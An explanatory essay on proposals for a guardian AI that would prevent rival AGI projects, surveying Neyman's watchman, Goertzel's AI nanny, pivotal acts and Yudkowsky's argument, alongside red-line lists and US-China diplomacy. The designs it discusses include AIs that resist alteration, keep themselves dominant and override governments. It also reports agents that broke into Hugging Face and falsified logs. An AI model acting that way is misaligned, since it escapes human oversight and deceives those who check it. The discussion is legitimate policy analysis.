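# Banning rival AGI projects: the most disputed rule for preventing AI catastrophe

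## Guardian AI and the rule against rival AGI projects

A guardian AI is a proposed AI system, not yet built, with one limited job: preventing a short list of named catastrophes, including any that other AI systems would cause. Suppose its makers tell it to prevent engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the creation of unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Hardly anyone wants a pandemic or a nuclear war, but many people want AGI, and some of the world's largest companies are openly trying to build it for what they say are good ends. If the guardian judged their work unsafe, it would have to stop their research. People who agree about the rest of the list disagree about this rival-project rule, which treats other groups' unsafe AGI projects as a catastrophe to prevent.

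*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) describes a superhuman AI that would keep the peace among countries. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state is the smallest possible government. It protects people from violence and theft, and it breaks up any militia that could stop it from doing so. Neyman's watchman would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and it would stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that isn't aligned to it. Neyman calls this last duty a possible "sticking point", because countries may want powerful AI of their own. But the duty is hard to drop, because Neyman considers a rival system of similar strength the biggest threat to the watchman's ability to keep the peace.

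The rule also addresses a gap in most safety research. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call a safety measure local if it affects only one AI, and global if it covers every AI on Earth. Most of the measures researchers had suggested were local. Even if one laboratory worked out how to make its own system perfectly safe, a less careful laboratory could still build a dangerous one. Preventing that requires either getting everyone to use the safe method or stopping those who won't.

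### The terms

Definitions of AGI agree on the general idea but differ on how capable a system must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities from a well-established theory of human intelligence, each worth 10%, and counts 100% as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Current models are far ahead of both, but whether a system counts as AGI still depends heavily on the test. Under this one, an AI that outclassed every living mathematician but couldn't remember last week's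 conversation would not qualify.

By September 2026 the choice had become a practical matter. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman more or less agreed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. It also reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A legal limit of, say, 80% would have covered the model only with the second set-up. If Huang and Brockman are right, anyone enforcing a rule against unsafe AGI projects would already have to judge existing products.

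Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way. The word now has a second meaning in the US government. An executive order of September 2026 tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order takes its definition from an existing statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including film-recommendation engines. Senator Bernie Sanders's call that winter for Congress to ban superintelligence therefore made sense only in the technical meaning, because a ban using the order's definition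 would have outlawed almost all AI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these intentions can belong to developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. This matters for the rival-project rule because it means a project can be unsafe in two ways. Its AI might end up outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, or its AI might do exactly what its owners want, and they might want to conquer their neighbours. Better alignment helps with the first danger but not the second, because it makes the AI more obedient to those owners. Neyman's watchman would apply a further standard by stopping a powerful AI that isn't aligned to the watchman itself, even if that AI faithfully served the people who built it.

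### Overlapping consensus, and the case for a short list

A system that can override governments is easier to defend if it uses that power only against things nearly everybody wants prevented. The philosopher John Rawls developed the most influential account of this kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus.

Rawls was concerned with democracies, where citizens hold different religions and moral views but a country can have only one law on any given matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that citizens in an overlapping consensus support the same basic laws, each for reasons within their own worldview. Its example is religious freedom, which the Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 to be every person's right, based on human dignity as known through revelation and reason. A Muslim might affirm the same right on Islamic grounds, and an atheist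 on grounds unrelated to revelation, so they and Catholics can support it without settling their disagreement about God.

Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that holds because neither side can currently do better. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that a settlement resting only on self-interest or group interest cannot be stable, since it depends on circumstances that happen to favour it. If one side grows stronger, it no longer has a reason to keep the truce.

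For a guardian AI, the idea suggests a short list of catastrophes to prevent. Someone who judges policies by total welfare opposes an engineered pandemic because of the deaths and suffering. A Catholic can oppose it because each victim has a dignity that no one may violate, and a nationalist because it would destroy the nation. They don't need to agree on what a good future looks like, and a guardian limited to preventing such catastrophes doesn't need an answer either. A guardian ordered to create a just world would have to choose among their views, and those whose views it rejected would have good reason to fight its creation.

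Rawls's idea fits only loosely, because he had in mind a complete conception of justice within one democratic society, whereas a guardian's list is a handful of prohibitions covering many countries, not all of them democracies. What philosophers call convergence theories fit more closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* summarizes them as holding that a policy can be publicly justified if people with different points of view each have good grounds for it. This standard suits the dispute over rival projects because it can apply to one rule at a time.

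Neyman expects the major powers to reach agreement through something closer to a bargain. They would accept the guardian AI to get through a dangerous period peacefully, and they would trade concessions to do so, perhaps including an exception for Taiwan to bring China in. Neyman's precedent is the US Constitution, whose framers compromised even over the slave trade because the states badly wanted a union. In Rawls's terms, this looks a lot like a modus vivendi, and the American compromises over slavery eventually ended in civil war.

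Ordinary laws need willing obedience, so an agreement decays when people stop believing in it. A guardian much stronger than every government might escape that fate because it doesn't depend on their continued belief. Neyman's watchman would keep itself the most capable AI until its duties changed or it retired. This ought to worry a follower of Rawls, since stability would come from the machine rather than from willing support. Legitimacy would have to be settled at the start, and Rawls's test is demanding. People who live under coercive rules must be able to endorse the basic arrangements freely, and not because someone dominates them or keeps them uninformed. If a competent research group sincerely thinks its own project is safe, its refusal to endorse the ban on rival projects is harder to dismiss than a would-be bioterrorist's refusal to endorse the pandemic rule, which carries little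 weight.

It is also unclear which rule would break the consensus. One commenter on Neyman's essay had independently come up with a similar scheme called "Guardian AI", based on Charles Stross's novels, in which a powerful AI intervenes in human affairs only to prevent the creation of other powerful self-improving AIs. The rule against rival projects is therefore its only rule. The commenter would add a rule against self-replicating weapons such as engineered viruses, but thinks problems begin when the list expands to general peacekeeping. Another commenter doubts that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, even if it wanted protection from rogue superintelligence. Neyman's full list would also stop premature claims to outer space and extortion in negotiations between states, and each addition gives some government a new reason to refuse.

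### Five questions any version of the rule must answer

The rule "prevent unsafe rival projects" is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been followed. A usable version must specify whom it binds, what it forbids, who judges compliance, who enforces it, and when it ends.

Rules against rival AGI projects differ on whether they bind the enforcer. Neyman's watchman AI is exempt from its own rule. It has to keep improving itself, or build stronger successors, so that it can safely let other people's AI improve too. The others may therefore advance but may never catch up on their own terms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no exceptions, in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Other rules fall between these two, such as one that binds companies but exempts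 the military programmes of the governments that wrote it.

The rule could ban any superintelligence, however careful its makers are, or only unsafe projects, which would let a careful rival continue. The stage at which the guardian AI intervenes also matters. Neyman would let it either block a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or audit the resulting AI, perhaps with extensive oversight during training. A rival could keep its project under an audit but not under a block, so two treaties with the same wording about "preventing unsafe ASI" could have very different effects.

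Someone then has to decide how the rule's wording applies to particular cases. Neyman suggests a court-like body of people, AIs or people with AI assistance, but admits that this leaves open how to appoint its members. The watchman could also resolve doubtful cases itself, by simulating what a chosen panel of people would agree to or by working out a fair bargain among the powers, weighted by their strength. These methods would give different verdicts. A bargain weighted by strength favours the strongest country, including on whose AI project counts as unsafe. The Future of Life Institute's statement would make the ban depend on "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, but it names no body to certify that consensus.

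Enforcement doesn't have to fall to a single AI. Neyman also considers an American and a Chinese watchman that oversee each other's blocs, several systems that divide the job and check one another, and an ordinary treaty under which each side verifies the other's training procedures. The treaty would suit a world that doesn't yet trust AI with the job, though it might need more force behind it than the word "treaty" suggests. Turchin and colleagues considered a United Nations agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They concluded that the new agency would have to act much faster than the IAEA and have authority to use force. They thought it would amount to a world government for containing AI, and that perhaps only a spectacular accident could win support for it.

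The rule could expire on a set date. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a mildly superhuman guardian that would hand over control within 200 years, a number he called somewhat arbitrary. The rule could also end when certain conditions are met. In the Future of Life Institute's statement, these are scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". Or it could last until the parties agree to change it. Neyman would require a consensus of the world's major powers, without naming the United States or China in case they no longer matter in a century. Since the guardian would resist any attempt to alter it outside the agreed procedure, a badly drafted exit clause could be permanent. A commenter adds that the terms of any exit would depend on what happens if the talks fail. Today the last resort is war. A guardian that forbids war would require a different last resort,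 which the founders might need to specify before anyone knew what the dispute was about.

### The five positions

The main views on the rival-project rule differ in how they answer these questions.

- A guardian AI should stop every unsafe rival, either under a standing mandate or through what some writers call a pivotal act, a decisive step in which the first aligned AI prevents others from building unaligned ones.
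- Nobody should build superintelligence, and the prohibition should bind the people who enforce it as much as everyone else.
- A developer that takes safety seriously should stay ahead of the rest, so that the most careful project reaches superintelligence first.
- States should deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, an arrangement that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy*.
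- No company, state or AI should have the power to stop all the others, and safety should come from many capable actors who can defend themselves and check each other.

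## How this rule differs from other forbidden catastrophes

If the rule against rival projects is harder to agree on than the rest of a guardian AI's list, it should be rare in the lists of forbidden AI outcomes, or "red lines", that scientists, campaigners and governments have endorsed. A red line can prohibit a harmful use of AI by people or a harmful behaviour by an AI system acting on its own (World Economic Forum, 2025). The rival-project rule applies earlier because it prohibits building a system in the first place, when no one has yet used it or seen how it behaves.

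### What the published lists forbid

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. It also says that no AI should seek undue power, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. The signatories on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

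All five lines concern what an AI does or can do. The first comes closest to a limit on building AGI, because it also covers an AI that creates new systems as capable as itself. But a company whose staff approved and assisted each step would not cross it, even if AI did most of the work. The signatories also wanted international institutions "to govern AGI development safely and inclusively", so they evidently expected someone to develop AGI.

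The Beijing signatories' enforcement plan is stricter than the list itself. Governments would register large training runs, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines, and countries with weaker rules would lose access to global markets. Under IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would make their case to their own national authorities, both for systems they develop and for systems they release. A company that couldn't make the case for its AGI would presumably have to stop, which makes this a conditional ban on development, though mostly one that each government applies at home. The Beijing signatories also wanted an international audit of whether each country's rules were strict enough, but they didn't say who would carry it out.

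The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, has much broader backing. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. A ban on rival AGI projects could stop the work of all three companies. However, signing committed them to little, because the campaign gives only examples of red lines and doesn't endorse any particular one.

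Most of the examples restrict the release of dangerous systems or particular uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Two would forbid developing certain kinds of AI, namely AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, and AI that people couldn't immediately shut down after losing control of it. A superintelligence that always asked permission and had a working off switch would break neither rule. Neyman's watchman AI might break both, since it has to keep improving itself and would resist changes outside the agreed procedure.

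The Future Society also collected red lines at its 2025 Athens Roundtable, which brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) sorts them into seven areas and warns that not all participants agreed on the specific lines.

| Forbidden outcome | IDAIS, Beijing | *Global Call*, examples | The Future Society, areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
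| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI escaping human control | Self-copying, self-improvement, power seeking | Self-copying, self-improvement, no off switch | Yes, as a general area |
| Deception or manipulation | Of designers and regulators | Of the public, including children | Of the public, including children |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | No | Yes, without meaningful human control | Yes |
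| AI authority over nuclear launch | No | Yes | Not named, but military escalation is |
| Building AGI or superintelligence as such | No | No | Not a separate area |

Governments have not gone further. In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. In it, they call for mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they do not ask developers to stay below those thresholds. No American or Chinese leader signed. Two months earlier, an assembly of Nobel laureates and others had adopted the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which calls for restraint in AI's "most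 destabilizing applications". This covers uses of AI but not its development.

Campaigners do ask for more. Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the leaders' declaration and that week's UN speeches in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He demanded a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI in a repeating cycle. His institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit all development of superintelligence until its conditions of scientific consensus and public support are met.

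The *Global Call*'s organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. A ban on building AGI evidently isn't one of theirs, though its absence doesn't prove that people would reject it. Two other red lines have also been openly disputed. By the organisers' account, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The rival-project rule is therefore probably the most contested item on a short list of catastrophes like a guardian's, but longer lists include comparably contested items. Autonomous weapons are contested for much the same reason as AGI, because powerful institutions want them.

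### What the United States and China have agreed

Any rule against rival projects would need the agreement of the United States and China, or something strong enough to overrule them. Their firmest commitment on AI concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). The commitment appears in these meeting summaries, not in a treaty. It limits one use of AI, and a country could honour it while building any system it liked.

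The next written step came at the Washington summit of September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects it to deal with serious accidents, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in the same article that even this would require both governments to first make their own companies report incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

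Neither government promised to slow down. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The results of the Shenzhen talks in November 2026 are harder to establish, because they rest on what officials said afterwards. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's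 *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when they would exist. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that the two sides should ensure AI always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's view and doesn't mention Trump agreeing.

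None of these commitments, written or spoken, covers stopping development. Xi's phrase "always under human control" comes nearest. Taken literally, it would forbid both a superintelligence that nobody could control and a guardian AI that could overrule governments, but neither side has shown any sign of reading it that way. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that earlier on the day of the talks, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

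### Public and expert opinion

The American public seems much keener on a ban than its government is. In a survey of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% preferred fast, unregulated development. Robust regulation of advanced AI, a broader and milder demand, had 73% support. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, and the 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence on conditions. Still, support for a ban was only nine points lower than support for robust regulation, which is a small gap if the ban is supposed to be unusually divisive.

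However, the survey measured support for the restriction, not for a guardian AI enforcing it, and much of the dispute over the rival-project rule is about who gets to impose it. Someone can agree that all companies should wait for proof of safety and still be appalled at one country's AI shutting down another country's laboratories.

It is harder to say what AI researchers think of a ban. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That forecast doesn't show whether the experts would support a ban, and it predates three years of rapid progress. In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders issued an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be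 close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Because the signatories chose to sign, their number doesn't show how many colleagues disagree. They may also be alarmed by the speed of research and still want their own laboratories to continue.

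### The contrast with biological weapons

The *Global Call* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, negotiated during the Cold War, as evidence that hostile states can agree on binding limits. The convention has been in force since 1975, and its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". At first sight, it looks like a good model for the rival-project rule because it forbids development as well as use.

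The superpowers had less to lose from agreeing to ban germ weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969 and still had a nuclear arsenal to deter attacks. Germ weapons have few uses besides killing people, whereas AGI might cure diseases and make its owners rich, and some people think it would also make them dominant. Rendall and colleagues recount that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and that Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that's right, a deal may be easier to reach than the American rhetoric suggests, but even a government that isn't racing might hesitate to give up the option.

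People also knew what they were banning. Plague and smallpox had killed enormous numbers of people long before anyone drafted the convention, but nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, let alone one that escaped control. There have been smaller incidents. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. This looks like an early version of the catastrophe to someone already worried about superintelligence, but a sceptic can call it a serious security failure that better security would fix. The incident can therefore be used to argue for either a ban or a hotline, and Washington and Beijing have so far chosen a hotline.

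Safe and unsafe AGI projects are also hard to tell apart early on. Both need the same chips and similar engineers, and both begin with long training runs. They may differ mainly in how the developers test the finished system and what they do when a test goes badly, and by then the dangerous system may already exist. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. A guardian that waited for clear evidence might act too late, but if it acted on the size of a training run, it would stop careful projects along with careless ones.

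This rule also differs in who makes it. Under the convention every member gives up the same weapons. A guardian's makers would keep the most powerful AI in the world and forbid everyone else to match it, which is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Rivals would suspect that safety was an excuse. Trump explained pressure to slow down by saying "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Bessent, for his part, gave safety as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both men may have been sincere, but their conclusions also suited their own side.

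These contrasts are real, but they are less sharp than the usual picture of the convention suggests. Weapons work and medical work overlap. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and much of its equipment would work equally well in a weapons programme. The convention has no inspectorate to check which purpose a laboratory serves. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, so at least one government valued these weapons enough to cheat. Some states also gave up more than others by joining. States with nuclear weapons could do without germ weapons, but for a poorer state these might have been the only weapons of mass destruction within reach.

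The convention does have a test based on purpose. A government may grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to make a bomb. The test is hard to apply to a secretive state, but the criterion is clear. It would rule out an AGI project whose owners wanted to conquer their neighbours, but not one whose owners had peaceful aims and lost control of what they built.

The argument over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, sometimes including the ability to spread more easily, is therefore a closer biological comparison. Defenders say the work helps people prepare for pandemics, while critics fear a leak could start one. Both sides can accept that the scientists have good intentions, because they disagree about whether the laboratory is careful enough and whether the knowledge is worth the risk. The United States paused funding for such experiments on influenza,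 SARS and MERS in 2014, and in 2017 replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Scientists who had readily supported the ban on germ weapons disagreed about this research.

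## The case for a guardian AI that stops every rival

Some people who worry about unsafe AI never expected governments to do much more than set up a hotline, and they would have an AI stop dangerous projects instead.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has since become better known for promoting decentralised AI, sketched such a guardian AI in 2011. He hoped for a Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence that could end disease, scarcity and death. But nobody knew how to make one turn out well, and he feared that dangerous technology would arrive before anyone found out. His "AI nanny" would delay the Singularity in the meantime. He chose the name because a nanny watches over children until they grow up, then leaves.

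The nanny would be smarter than people by roughly the margin that separates people from apes. Goertzel considers this mild, though it has been wide enough for people to decide which apes survive. The nanny would have access to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in the physical world. It would also control a huge number of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve an explicit set of goals, and its makers would program in at least these:

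- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods
- preventing the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
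- staying open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its goals

The goal about threatening technologies covers rival projects, and it doesn't mention safety. It would apply to a careless laboratory, and also to a careful one whose AI would be cleverer than the nanny, because that AI could take control before the handover date. Goertzel accepts that if someone worked out how to build a safe, self-improving superintelligence after only 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180. He replies that patience is a virtue and that people would be having a pretty good time.

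Goertzel also relies on the absence of rivals to argue that the nanny itself would behave safely. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that this holds for an AI competing for survival against others of similar strength, and the nanny would have no such competitors. If someone built a rival without the nanny detecting it, this argument would no longer apply. Even without rivals, the argument may be weaker than he thinks, because an AI ordered to abolish scarcity would still have a use for more robots and factories.

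The main protection for rivals is the nanny AI's inhibition against doing what a strong majority of humanity would oppose. The AI would be reluctant to close a laboratory that most people wanted to keep open. The inhibition would do little to protect a research group that most people feared or had never heard of.

After 200 years, control would pass to another AI, not back to governments. If nobody knew by then how to build a trustworthy successor, people could relaunch the nanny for another couple of centuries. Goertzel's journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

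Goertzel concedes that installing any of these AI nannies would take something like a world government. One party could build the nanny and switch it on without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they do now. He thinks an open, international and democratic project would make the developers less likely to secretly program the nanny to obey only them. They would also have a selfish reason not to do so, because anyone who suspected a secret password might torture them for it. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the nanny took over, when nobody could undo the mistake.

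### The premises behind the nanny

Goertzel bases his argument on five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even if people wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, people become less able to monitor its development worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. Building an AI nanny is a much easier technical problem than building an AI that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
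5. Imposing a permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

He calls the last premise normative, meaning it concerns what people should want. The other four are empirical, so evidence could count for or against them, and he considers each likely but not certain. The objection to very long constraints explains why the nanny has to be temporary, although 200 years seems strangely long for someone who holds that objection.

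The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that putting one machine in charge of the world is better than living with the risk. Someone could accept all five premises and still reject that judgement. Goertzel makes this judgement elsewhere in the essay. He hates bosses and bureaucracies, but he suspects that without governments armed gangs would dominate the world, and he thinks dangerous technology similarly makes a nanny necessary. He agrees with critics that the idea is "odious" and asks them for a less odious but realistic alternative. The comparison with government is limited, because people can vote out or overthrow a bad government, whereas the nanny's makers would design it so that nobody could remove it.

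### What makes an act pivotal

The nanny would supervise the world for two centuries. Other writers have looked for a single act that would be enough. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines the term as an act that will make a large positive difference a billion years later.

Arbital calls this a guarded definition, one kept deliberately narrow because people will be tempted to stretch it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher would rather write about self-driving lorries putting drivers out of work. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step is possible, but the lorries are only one small influence among many. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis don't count as pivotal either, because neither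 would solve the alignment problem.

The word "pivotal" once covered disasters as well as successes. Researchers repeatedly found they lacked a clear term for the successes alone, so by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for good events that "upset the current gameboard". Such an event settles the outcome or drastically improves the odds.

Arbital illustrates this with a deck of cards in which the red aces are good superintelligences, the black aces are disastrous ones, and the many other cards are lesser AI systems. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or another card stops it. A brilliant chess program is an ordinary card, because more powerful systems will follow it regardless. A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, whereas one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.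 A joker that permanently prevented any ace from appearing would be hugely significant but not necessarily good, presumably because it would rule out the red aces too.

Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes a limited AI that would "prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences", ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. This is the most permissive form of the guardian AI's rule against rivals. Because it covers only hostile superintelligences, a careful project could continue if the guardian could distinguish it from a dangerous one.

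The list also includes acts that wouldn't stop anyone. An AI might scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them more than 800 years to work on alignment for every month outside. So someone can believe in pivotal acts without believing that anyone must shut down a rival.

### From one safe AI to a rule for everyone

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) supplies the missing argument. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI. The reasoning has roughly these steps:

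1. An unaligned AGI could destroy the world, whoever builds it.
2. The ability to build one spreads, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five others will be able to.
3. If one group builds a safe AI, that alone does nothing to change what the others build.
4. At least one of the others will build an unaligned AGI unless someone prevents it.
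5. The leading group must therefore use its own AI to prevent this, while few or no other groups have AGI.

Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one won't stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of an act that would stop them is burning all GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. He doesn't advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. The act has to be drastic because the other groups don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the group that would try. He thinks using a chatbot to improve public debate would be "cool" but wouldn't stop the other groups.

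The argument turns a safety goal into a mandate over other people by predicting that at least one later group will build an unaligned AGI unless someone prevents it. Without that prediction, the leading group could publish its safe method and trust everyone else to use it, or all the groups could agree to wait. The prediction makes the leading group responsible for overseeing every AGI project in the world, including future projects whose founders will sincerely believe they are safe. The leading group would also have to stay strong enough to overrule them all.

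Yudkowsky argues that voluntary restraint only buys time, because even if every powerful group held back, weaker groups would eventually be able to build AGI with a small fraction of the world's computing power. He allows one exception, a complete halt to both hardware and software progress worldwide.

Others had more hope for diplomacy. Haydn Belfield's *The rival AI deployment problem* (2022) suggests that the least bad option may be for the major states to agree on permitted uses of advanced AI before anyone deploys it. Belfield and Rob Bensinger argued about the timing in the comments under Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). Bensinger expected AI to go from matching the best human scientists to far surpassing them in about a year, or perhaps five. He thought most hopes for governance depended on having something more like fifty years.

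Belfield considered fifty years too pessimistic. Strategists had largely developed the theory of nuclear deterrence by about 1960, and the superpowers had an arms-control agreement by 1972. Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968, and states signed it four years later. He compared the AI of 2022 with nuclear weapons in early 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis and the hotline that followed in 1963. The US-China channel for AI incidents, agreed in September 2026, fits his sequence rather well. But the superpowers took nine years after setting up their hotline to agree on limits to their weapons, which would be too slow for Bensinger's window.

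Yudkowsky's organisation has since turned to the exception he allowed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares also works, did mainly technical research until about 2022. It now focuses on warning people about the race to superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes a sample treaty meant to show that a global halt to frontier AI development is possible. If governments can enforce such a halt, they don't need a powerful AI to stop rival projects.

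### Deciding for everyone else

A pivotal act would let a handful of people make a decision on behalf of eight billion. Soares agrees that a small group shouldn't directly decide how the future goes, and he would like a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he argues that whoever can prevent the catastrophe should do so, because everyone will die if they decline on the grounds that they have no right to act for everyone. He doesn't think a committee would do better, judging by how committee-run institutions perform today.

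Soares argues for separating the task of stopping the danger from the task of choosing the future. A few people may have to stop the next group from destroying the world, because that is urgent. Once the danger has passed, there is no rush to decide what the world should look like in a thousand years, so they should leave that to a process in which moral views can keep developing. Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. He thinks any group alive today would make the same mistake by locking in its own.

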